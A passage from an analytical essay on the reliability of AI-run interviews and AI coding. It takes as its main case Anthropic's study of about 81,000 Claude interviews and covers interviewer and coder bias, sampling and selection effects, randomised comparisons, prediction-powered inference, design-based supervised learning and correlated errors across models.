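The figure for the leading concern also depended on the classifier. Unreliability was a concern for 26.7% of people in the first coding and was mentioned as a harm by 37% in the second. Both figures may be correct, since the second coding used a different definition and covered the whole interview. But the 10-point gap is more than 30 times the margin of sampling error.

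Anthropic writes that people's hopes came from a few basic desires, while their concerns were more varied. This contrast comes partly from the coding. Claude assigned each person only one of nine hopes but could assign several concerns, drawn from 13 main ones and some less common ones. People averaged 2.3 concerns each. If Claude had coded hopes the same way, they might have looked just as varied.

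### Claude asking about AI

Claude filtered the responses, conducted the interviews, coded them and picked out the quotations, so one misreading could pass through every stage. The interviews were also about AI, and people may be polite about AI when talking to one, much as Black residents of Memphis gave white interviewers milder answers about the Army. But people who feel that a machine won't judge them may be franker. Politeness did not restrain everyone, since the participant in *Interview with Claude* ended by accusing Anthropic's staff of hubris.

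Anthropic says in a description of the tool that researchers validate and interpret its findings. Outsiders cannot repeat the coding because Anthropic lets only its own staff access the December responses. It did release transcripts from an earlier test of the interviewer with 1,250 professionals.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) is a second analysis of the same interviews. Claude rated how much more productive people said AI had made them, and the average was 5.1 out of 7. A reader who takes 4 as neutral will misread this average, because 2 means no change and the five points above it all stand for gains. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a footnote explaining that an earlier scale had produced "almost entirely 6s and 7s". Stretching the scale was a sensible way to distinguish large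 gains from very large ones. The post also objects that a company with an interest in the results controlled every stage. Anthropic's analysis says that surveys with direct questions should confirm its findings, because Claude inferred people's jobs and career stages from passing remarks.

### Whether the interview created the tensions

Anthropic's main finding is that hope and fear exist together in the same person. Across five pairs of a benefit and a related harm, people mentioned both 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as they would if the two were unrelated. For example, 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm. If these were unrelated, about 2% would have mentioned both. Since 22% mentioned at least one, about 6% must have mentioned both.

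The interview could have created some of this overlap, because it asked about hopes first and then asked what would go against them. In *Interview with Claude*, the interviewer also asked how the participant reconciled the two, and the participant answered, "I don't try to reconcile them."

Anthropic acknowledges that the order of the questions may have drawn attention to tensions. But it argues that an effect of the interview's structure should be roughly the same for every topic and group, whereas the ratios varied from 1.6 to 3.0.

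But a uniform effect would not give uniform ratios, because the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two shares. If half of all people mention a benefit, the ratio cannot exceed 2. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical uniform effect, using Anthropic's figures for the share of people mentioning each item. It assumes that each benefit and harm are otherwise unrelated, and that the interview prompts 20% of those who would otherwise mention only the benefit to add the harm.

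| Benefit and harm | Mention benefit | Mention harm | Highest possible ratio | Ratio under a uniform effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, cognitive atrophy | 33% | 17% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Better decisions, unreliability | 22% | 37% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Emotional support, dependence | 16% | 12% | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Saving time, illusory productivity | 50% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Economic empowerment, displacement | 28% | 18% | 3.6 | 1.7 |

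The same push gives ratios from 1.3 to 2.3, with the highest for emotional support, as in Anthropic's results. The variation in the ratios is therefore poor evidence against an effect of the interview. A real effect could also vary between hopes, because someone who has just hoped for emotional support can easily think of dependence as its downside, while other hopes have no downside as obvious.

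Other results in the study are stronger evidence that the tensions are real. The learning and economic pairs have similar shares, so a uniform effect would produce about the same correlation in both. But the economic pair had the weakest correlation of the five, at 0.16 against an average of 0.25, so a uniform effect cannot be the whole explanation. *What do you want from AI?* also reports in its appendix that the correlation between benefits and harms averaged 0.20 when people described experiences and 0.07 when they described expectations. If the question had merely led people to imagine a downside, the correlation should have been at least as strong for expectations.

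Two explanations remain that do not depend on people feeling torn. Talkative people mention more of everything. A classifier that tends to label dependence wherever it labels emotional support would also make the two overlap, even if people did not connect them. Anthropic could test the first explanation by comparing unrelated pairs, such as emotional support and job displacement. If those overlapped almost as much as emotional support and dependence, talkativeness would explain most of the pattern.

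### Positive sentiment in every country

Claude rated 67% of interviewees 5 or higher on the 7-point scale of sentiment toward AI, and the share was at least 60% in every country Anthropic shows. A day after publication, Anthropic changed "people" to "interviewees" in its statement that 67% view AI positively. The change matters because the participants had chosen to use Claude and then to spend time talking about it.

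This selection could produce both the high level and the narrow range. If only people who like AI keep using Claude, its users will be positive about AI even in a country where most people dislike it. Another possibility is that users around the world really do agree, since many have found AI useful. Either explanation could be true even if the interviewing and coding were perfect.

The interviewer or the coder may also have compressed differences between countries. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of transcripts in each country give no clear sign of the person's feelings, and that Claude scores all of these at 5, the lowest score counted as positive. Among the remaining people, 40% are positive in one country and 60% in another. The published figures would then be 64% and 76%, so both countries would seem to have a positive majority, and a 20-point difference would have shrunk to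 12. A habit of scoring unclear cases slightly above the midpoint could therefore look like a worldwide finding.

The study also found regional differences that very strong compression would have hidden. About 18% of interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Surveillance and privacy worried 17% of interviewees in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. Some of these differences could come from Claude understanding some languages better than others.

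Having humans code some of the transcripts could reveal compression in the coding. But because Claude conducted every interview and every participant used Claude, human coding could not separate real agreement from the effects of user selection or the interviewer's influence. That would require comparisons with people who don't use Claude and with other interviewers, which the study did not include.

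### A fixed questionnaire for the American public

Anthropic has also surveyed the general public through the Anthropic Public Record, and published the first results in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US population. People saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them and rated how worried they were.

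| Concern | Public Record | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss, or jobs and the economy | 64% | 22.3% |
| Cognitive dependency or atrophy | 56% | 16.3% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 13.6% |

The levels in the two studies are not comparable. The survey used a list, which reminds people of harms they would not have thought to mention, and it counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The interviews counted only concerns that came up in conversation. But these three concerns rank in the same order in both studies, which is modest evidence that the interviewer did not greatly distort their relative importance.

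Unreliability was the most common concern in the interviews, but job loss was the most common in the survey. This could be because Claude users have had more opportunity to see AI make mistakes. About four in five of those who mentioned unreliability as a harm in the second coding had experienced it themselves. The difference could also come from the questions, because survey respondents chose from a list of 20 harms that may not have included unreliability. Anthropic's written summary of the survey does not discuss it.

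In the survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never use it. For cognitive dependency, it was 46% and 62%. Job loss was still the top worry among daily users, so the different populations explain some of the difference in levels of worry but not necessarily the difference in ranking.

The contrast is greater for hopes. In the survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes from a list of 17, while therapy and reducing loneliness were near the bottom. In the interviews, personal transformation, which included therapeutic support and companionship, came second. People may be more willing to tell an AI about loneliness than to choose it from a list, or Claude users may be more interested in such uses. The survey also listed curing diseases as an option, while the interviewer asked people about their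 own lives.

The two studies differ in their participants, questions, answer formats and coding, so neither can be used to check the other. A clean test would have to randomly assign people from the same population to different instruments.

### An interviewer with no standpoint to declare

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that an interviewer's background affects which questions they ask, how they interpret the answers and what people are willing to tell them. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk about debt more easily with an interviewer who did too. Qualitative researchers therefore describe their own position and consider how it may have affected the study. An AI interviewer has no life history to describe and, in their view, cannot reflect on its assumptions. It still isn't neutral, because it takes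 on assumptions from its training data and its developers' choices.

In the error model, a declared standpoint gives readers a clue to the direction of an interviewer's error but doesn't measure it, and researchers may be wrong about how they affect people. Developers could partly substitute for such a declaration by publishing the model version and the full instructions, which other researchers could test. Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not publish the instructions for the follow-up questions.

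Cotter and colleagues' objection also challenges the error model, which assumes that each person has a true view that a better instrument would record more accurately. They say that understanding comes from a shared human exchange, not from extracting insights that people already have. If they are right, every interview partly produces its answers, and whether the probe revealed or produced a love of family is a false choice. But Anthropic reports the percentage of people who hold each hope, and those percentages are useful only if another competent interviewer would have obtained similar ones.

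A reader commenting below the article replied that human researchers would find it extremely difficult to conduct 80,000 interviews in so many countries and languages. At 10 to 15 minutes each, the interviews would take between 13,000 and 20,000 hours. Finishing in a week would require roughly 340 to 500 people who together spoke all 70 languages, each interviewing for 40 hours. Human interviewers have come close to this scale over a longer period. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the USC Shoah Foundation's archive at roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide.

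The reply is a good reason to use an AI for a study of this size, but it doesn't show that a study of values needs to be this large. Because one interviewer's error limits the effective sample size, most of the 80,000 interviews do little to improve the worldwide percentages. The extra interviews help more with small groups that a smaller study would barely reach, such as speakers of less common languages, though Claude may also be most likely to misread those groups' answers.

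## How to detect and correct an error shared by every interview

Interviewing more people cannot reveal a shared error, because every new interview contains it. Running the same AI again on the same transcripts helps only with occasional mistakes. Suppose an AI coder reads each transcript five times and the researchers keep the majority answer. If the AI misreads a remark about duty as religious in 30% of readings, the majority answer will be wrong about 16% of the time, but at a misreading rate of 90%, it will be wrong about 99% of the time.

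To find the mistakes an AI makes repeatedly, researchers have to compare it with an instrument that makes different ones. This is easier for coding than for interviewing. Two coders can read the same transcript without affecting each other, but a person's first interview can affect their answers in a second one on the same subject. Researchers therefore have to compare interviewers on separate groups of people.

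### Assigning people to interviewers at random

An interpenetrated study randomly assigns each participant to one of several interviewers, such as the usual AI, the same AI with different instructions, another model or a trained person. Afterwards, everyone answers the same rating question. Because the assignment is random, the groups' true averages should be almost equal. Any larger gap between the measured averages is the difference between the interviewers' errors.

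Researchers can measure the effect of the instructions or the model by changing one and keeping the other fixed. But a gap between two models may only mean that the instructions suit one of them better. Wuttke and colleagues, for example, gave up on GPT-5 because the instructions they had written for GPT-4o worked badly with it.

The main cost is the number of people. For two groups of equal size,

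people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The table uses a 7-point question with a standard deviation of 2.

| What researchers want to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A shift of 0.35 points | about 510 |
| A shift of 0.2 points | about 1,600 |
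| A shift of 0.1 points | about 6,300 |
| A shift that differs by 0.1 points between two halves of the population | about 25,000 |

Using human interviewers raises these numbers because the interviewers also differ from one another. With a ρ of 0.03 and 35 interviews per interviewer, detecting a 0.1-point gap between humans and an AI requires about 9,500 people per group and 270 human interviewers. If 80,000 people are talking to the AI anyway, about 6,600 human interviews are enough. The Copenhagen experiment by Guven and colleagues had 41 participants and two human interviewers. On a question like this one, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.75 points or more, and the two interviewers' biases would typically shift the human average by 0.25 points.

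Random assignment on the necessary scale is possible, at least for an organization that already employs many interviewers. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to be interviewed by human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews, and applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The choice of interviewer therefore changed the outcome, although this result alone doesn't show which interviewer gave the more accurate picture of the applicants.

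Comparing versions of an AI costs much less. If 80,000 people take part and a random half of them get different instructions, the study can detect a shift as small as 0.04 points. Researchers can also vary several features at once, for example by leaving out all praise for one random half and reversing the question order for another, independently chosen half. Each person then counts in both comparisons. Interviews that add almost nothing to the precision of the national average are very useful for these comparisons.

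Before the study begins, researchers can screen interviewers on simulated people, who can start each interview with no memory of earlier ones. Ivey and colleagues had all five of their AI interviewers question the same 30 simulated participants on each subject, so differences between participants could not affect the comparison. They also used 30 real participants per interviewer and subject. That was enough to compare the interviewers' manner, but on a question whose answers had a standard deviation of 2, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.4 points or more. Simulated participants can reveal that an interviewer asks leading questions, but they may not change their answers in response as real people would.

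*The anchoring method* lists common problems that can spoil the comparison in human surveys, such as giving the hardest respondents to experienced interviewers or having daytime interviewers reach mostly people without jobs. An AI doesn't work shifts, but people can still abandon its interviews. In their German study, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice, chat or a choice of the two, and the share who finished varied between the groups. If impatient people leave one group more often, the remaining participants are no longer comparable.

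Knowing who is asking can also change the answers. Guven and colleagues told participants whether they would talk to a person or a machine, so any difference between the two kinds of interview combined the effect of the questions with the effect of that knowledge. Researchers surveying values may want to measure both effects together, since their participants will normally know that they are talking to an AI, but researchers who want to improve the questions need to separate them.

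### Why the correction helps regions more than the national average

Researchers can measure the gap between the answers collected by the AI and those collected by human interviewers, then subtract it, but this doesn't improve the estimate of the overall average. If the AI's group averages 4.95 and the human interviewers' group averages 4.60, subtracting the gap of 0.35 from 4.95 gives 4.60. That is the human average, so the AI's interviews have no effect on the result.

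Combining the human and AI interviews does help with smaller groups. In the earlier example of 160 regions, the typical error of a regional average was 0.43 points with 3,500 human interviews and 0.36 with 80,000 AI interviews. Subtracting the national gap from each region's AI average reduces the typical error to about 0.10 if the AI shifts every region's average by the same amount. If the shift varies between regions by a typical 0.2 points, the error is about 0.22, which is still better than either survey alone.

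These methods treat the human interviewers' average as the target, so the corrected figures keep any error those interviewers share. The figures also leave out people who refuse every kind of interview.

Researchers could check for these errors by asking whether people voted or gave to charity and comparing the answers with outside records, as others did with the postcards in Salt Lake City. But an interviewer who gets honest answers about voting may still distort answers about values. Researchers could also compare answers with later behavior. Wuttke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chopra and Haaland in which AI interviews predicted what individuals did six months later. But an AI that shifted everyone's answers equally would predict differences between individuals just as well, so this test cannot detect a constant shift.

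### Correcting the AI's codes with a human-coded subsample

Coding errors can be corrected more efficiently, because humans and the AI can code the same transcripts. Suppose the AI codes 30% of 80,000 transcripts as mentioning religion. Trained humans code a random 1,000 of the 80,000, the benchmark subsample, without seeing the AI's codes.

| Share of the 1,000 transcripts | Humans find religion | Humans do not | Total |
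|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds religion | 22% | 9% | 31% |
| AI does not | 2% | 67% | 69% |
| Total | 24% | 76% | 100% |

In the subsample, the human figure is 7 percentage points lower than the AI's. Adding this difference to the AI's result for all 80,000 gives

corrected share = 30% + (24% − 31%) = 23%

The corrected share is lower than the humans' 24% because the subsample happened to contain a slightly higher share of religious transcripts than the full set. The AI's figures show this difference (31% for the subsample and 30% for the full set), even though both are too high.

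The human code minus the AI's code is −1 for 9% of transcripts, +1 for 2% and zero for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and the sampling error of the 80,000 AI codes adds almost nothing.

| Estimate | Share | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
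| AI codes only | 30% | 0.16 | 29.7% to 30.3% |
| Human codes only | 24% | 1.35 | 21.4% to 26.6% |
| Corrected | 23% | 1.04 | 21.0% to 25.0% |

Humans would have to code about 1,700 transcripts to match the corrected estimate's precision without the AI. The AI's 80,000 codes have therefore saved them from coding only about 700 transcripts. If the AI disagreed with the humans on only 3% of transcripts, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, and humans alone would have to code more than 5,000 transcripts to match that.

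A correction for the whole population can be wrong for every group in it. In the earlier example, 20% of city residents and 24% of villagers mentioned religion, but the AI reported 22% and 18%. The city figure needs a correction of −2 points and the village figure needs +6. If the two groups are equally large, the overall correction is +2 points. Applying it to both gives 24% for the city and 20% for the villages, which reverses the true figures. Researchers who want to compare groups need enough human-coded transcripts from each.

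The human codes also have to be independent of the AI's. Fang and colleagues mention a cheaper procedure in which a language model drafts the benchmark codes and people verify them. But people who see a plausible code may just accept it, as respondents did when Barari and colleagues had chatbots ask them to confirm a category. Every mistake the coders accept is left out of the measured difference between the AI's codes and theirs, which makes the correction too small.

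### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this kind of correction into a general method. They note that for averages it is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. With n double-coded transcripts and N transcripts in all,

standard error = √[variance of (AI code − human code)/n + variance of AI codes/N]

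The same method works for medians and for regression coefficients, which measure how an answer varies with traits such as age. It uses the double-coded records to measure how far the AI's errors distort the result, then removes that distortion. It requires no assumption about how accurate the AI is.

The correction assumes that the double-coded transcripts come from the same population as the rest. Humans cannot code only the English transcripts and use the result to correct the Bengali ones. The correction also assumes that the AI coder doesn't depend on the human codes. If researchers rewrite the AI's instructions until it matches the human codes on the 1,000 double-coded transcripts, it will look more accurate on those than it is on the other 79,000. Fang and colleagues therefore advise keeping the double-coded transcripts strictly separate from those used to develop the instructions.

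If the AI's codes are poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human codes alone. In the example, this would happen if the AI and the humans disagreed on more than about 19% of transcripts while their averages stayed 7 points apart. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method, avoids the problem by giving the AI's codes less weight when they follow the human codes less closely. Here the best weight would be about 0.67, giving a share of 23.3% with a standard error of 0.9 points.

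Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, mainly for regressions. Researchers choose each transcript for human coding with a probability, π, that they know and that is never zero. A statistical model, fitted on other human-coded transcripts, predicts the human code from the AI's code and any other useful information. The method then gives every transcript a corrected code:

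corrected code = prediction + (R/π) × (human code − prediction)

R is 1 if humans coded the transcript and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 transcripts drawn from 80,000, π is 1/80, so each human-coded transcript represents 80 transcripts. If the model predicts 0.7 for a transcript and the humans code it 0, the corrected code is 0.7 − 80 × 0.7, or −55.3. That value is meaningless for one person, but the extreme values balance out across the set. If every transcript has the same π and the prediction is the AI's code, the average of the corrected codes is 23%, as before.

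Because π can vary, researchers can have humans code a larger share of transcripts from villages, or of those that are hard for the AI to code, and the formula adjusts for this. The method remains valid in large samples however biased the AI is. Ignoring the bias can make confidence intervals unreliable even when the AI seems accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, AI labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

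The method does not cover transcripts that had no chance of being selected, so a correction based on last year's interviews may be wrong for this year's.

Correcting the bias also makes real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of reducing wrong conclusions from AI labels. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method lowered the rate of false differences to the expected level, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone kept the rate of false differences to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for a mix of human and AI labels without a correction.

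A corrected study misses small differences because its standard error depends mostly on the number of human codes. Suppose two countries each have 40,000 AI-coded transcripts, 500 of them double-coded, with the error rates from the example. After correction, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Without correction, it would seem able to detect a difference of 1 point, but that calculation leaves out the AI's bias.

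### When the human coders are wrong too

A benchmark correction moves the AI's average to where the human coders would have put it. If the coders all miss religious expressions that only villagers use, the corrected average will also be too low, and its narrow interval will not reflect this error.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a two-step correction. The AI codes everything, ordinary coders code a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's codes are used to correct the coders' errors, and the improved human codes are then used to correct the AI's. In simulations with 50,000 records, coders coded about 5,000 and the expert reviewed 10% to 25% of those. When the ordinary codes contained useful information, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's codes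 alone.

The expert can review more of the transcripts on which coders disagree, but must also review some on which they agree, because otherwise an error that both coders make would go undetected. But Chew and Williams define the true code as the one the expert procedure would assign, so if the expert misunderstands villagers, the method will reproduce the misunderstanding. For values, it might help to include experts from the communities in the study, though they would make errors of their own.

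Correcting the codes also does not remove the interviewer's influence on the transcripts. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers can combine the designs by randomly assigning people to human or AI interviewers, then having both humans and an AI code a sample of transcripts from each group. They compare the interviewers using only the human codes, so the AI coder's mistakes cannot affect the comparison.

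### How much several models help

Using several AI models would reduce the shared error if the models made different mistakes. Let σ_a² be the variance of one model's error in the survey average, and r the correlation between the errors of any two models. The average of J models has J variances and J(J − 1) covariances of r × σ_a² each, all divided by J². This gives

variance of the average error = σ_a² × [(1 − r)/J + r]

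Adding models shrinks the first part but not the part equal to r. The table shows how much of a single model's error variance remains.

| Correlation, r | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% |

When r is 0.6, averaging five models still leaves 68% of a single model's error variance. If one model's typical error is 0.35 points, the typical error of the average is 0.29 points.

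The models' disagreement would understate that error. In this example, their averages would typically have a standard deviation of 0.22 points. An analyst who treated the models' errors as independent would divide this by the square root of 5 and report an uncertainty of 0.10 points, about a third of the real figure.

Models' errors seem to be highly correlated, at least on some tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

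| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using models from two companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors will differ. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

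Their third test is closer to coding an interview. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and people rated 450 of the same pairs. Different models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a rater who is too harsh on one résumé makes every model look too generous. The figure also describes errors on individual résumés, whereas r in the formula describes errors in a survey's average. An r of 0.6 is therefore plausible for a survey, but nobody has measured r for interviews about values.

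These models date from early 2025 or earlier. If accuracy and similarity have kept rising together, today's models may share even more of their remaining errors.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such measurements depend on how researchers expect independent models to behave. Suppose two coders each misread 5% of easy transcripts and 45% of hard ones, and half the transcripts are hard. Each coder is wrong 25% of the time, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on about 6% of transcripts. They are actually both wrong on about 10%, even if neither coder's mistake on a given transcript makes the other's more likely. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty in the same two leaderboards, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

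Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look difficult, and the shared error seems to disappear. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies, whose answers showed that some of the questions were not hard for every model. They concluded that some real similarity remained in the Hugging Face data, because models grouped by developer and family in a way that subject specialization did not explain. They recommend trying several reasonable baselines and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

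For a survey's average, the reason the models' errors are correlated matters less than whether those errors cancel out. If five models all miscode hard-to-classify remarks about duty as religious, the reported religious share will be too high, whether the cause is the models or the remarks. Such remarks leave the average unbiased only if they lead to mistakes in both directions about equally often. Researchers can check this by comparing each model's codes with the human-coded subsample to see whether the models err in the same direction.

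Another AI model is a poor substitute for that subsample. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. An AI coder checked this way could look more accurate than it is.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes how often several trained models all misclassify the same person. If the mistake comes from random choices during training, training again on the same data can produce a model that classifies the person correctly. If the data contain nobody like that person, more models trained on the same data will not help, but more data may. For example, when a group makes up one in 1,000 of a population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of its members, and a sample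 of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance.

Their proofs concern programs that sort cases into two classes, and they don't estimate how often language models fail together. But competing developers train language models on much of the same public text, so people who have written little online may be poorly represented in all of them. For such groups, human interviewers and coders who know the community are likely to add more variety than another AI model.

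### When the model changes between surveys

If a model is updated without notice during a survey, one part of the sample may differ systematically from another, as Guven and colleagues point out. The update can then distort comparisons within that survey as well as between surveys. Researchers can prevent this by running the model on their own computers, as Guven and colleagues did, because it then stays the same until they change it. Users of a commercial service can request a dated version, as Wuttke and colleagues did, for as long as the company offers it.

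If a change of model is unavoidable, researchers can run the old and new versions side by side. Suppose the old model obtained an average of 4.95 last year. This year, half the participants talk to the old model and average 5.00, and the other half talk to the new one and average 5.15. The best estimate is that opinion rose by 0.05 points and that the new model adds 0.15. Without the overlap, researchers would have reported a rise of 0.20.

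With 6,300 people in each half, the estimate of the models' difference has a standard error of about 0.036 points. These errors accumulate if the survey changes models repeatedly, reaching about 0.07 after four changes. Running two versions side by side also can't reveal an error they share. The same model can also affect answers differently in a later year, for example if people have become more used to confiding in machines.

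For coding, the overlap requires no new interviews, because the new model can recode last year's transcripts. Researchers can also watch for unannounced changes by giving the AI coder the same few hundred transcripts every week. An AI interviewer could question the same simulated participants every week, and a sudden increase in leading questions would be a warning. A stable result on either test would rule out large changes in what the test measures, but not errors the AI may have made from the start.

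### Publishing the instructions and transcripts

Other researchers can test an instrument only if they know exactly what was used. Fang and colleagues advise recording the exact model version and instructions, and Guven and colleagues also published the settings that control the output's randomness. With this information, another team can run the same interviewer on a new random sample, or change one instruction and measure the effect. If the model is no longer available, they can still check its instructions for leading wording.

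With transcripts, outsiders can recode the answers and count leading questions, praise and repeated prompts. The transcripts should include the interviewer's turns, because an answer about faith means something different if the participant raised the subject. Publishing them may endanger participants' privacy, since a long account of someone's life can identify them even without a name. Outside researchers could instead code a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. Neither arrangement can show what a participant would have said to another interviewer.

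Researchers can also register their plans before a study begins. Wuttke and colleagues registered their hypotheses, analysis plan and criteria for failure, and listed where they later departed from the plan. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of models and instructions, which guards against selective reporting but does not change the AI's bias.

Such checks are far from routine. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested language models for coding or gave advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommended the models, at least under some conditions, 48 did not address how to validate the results.
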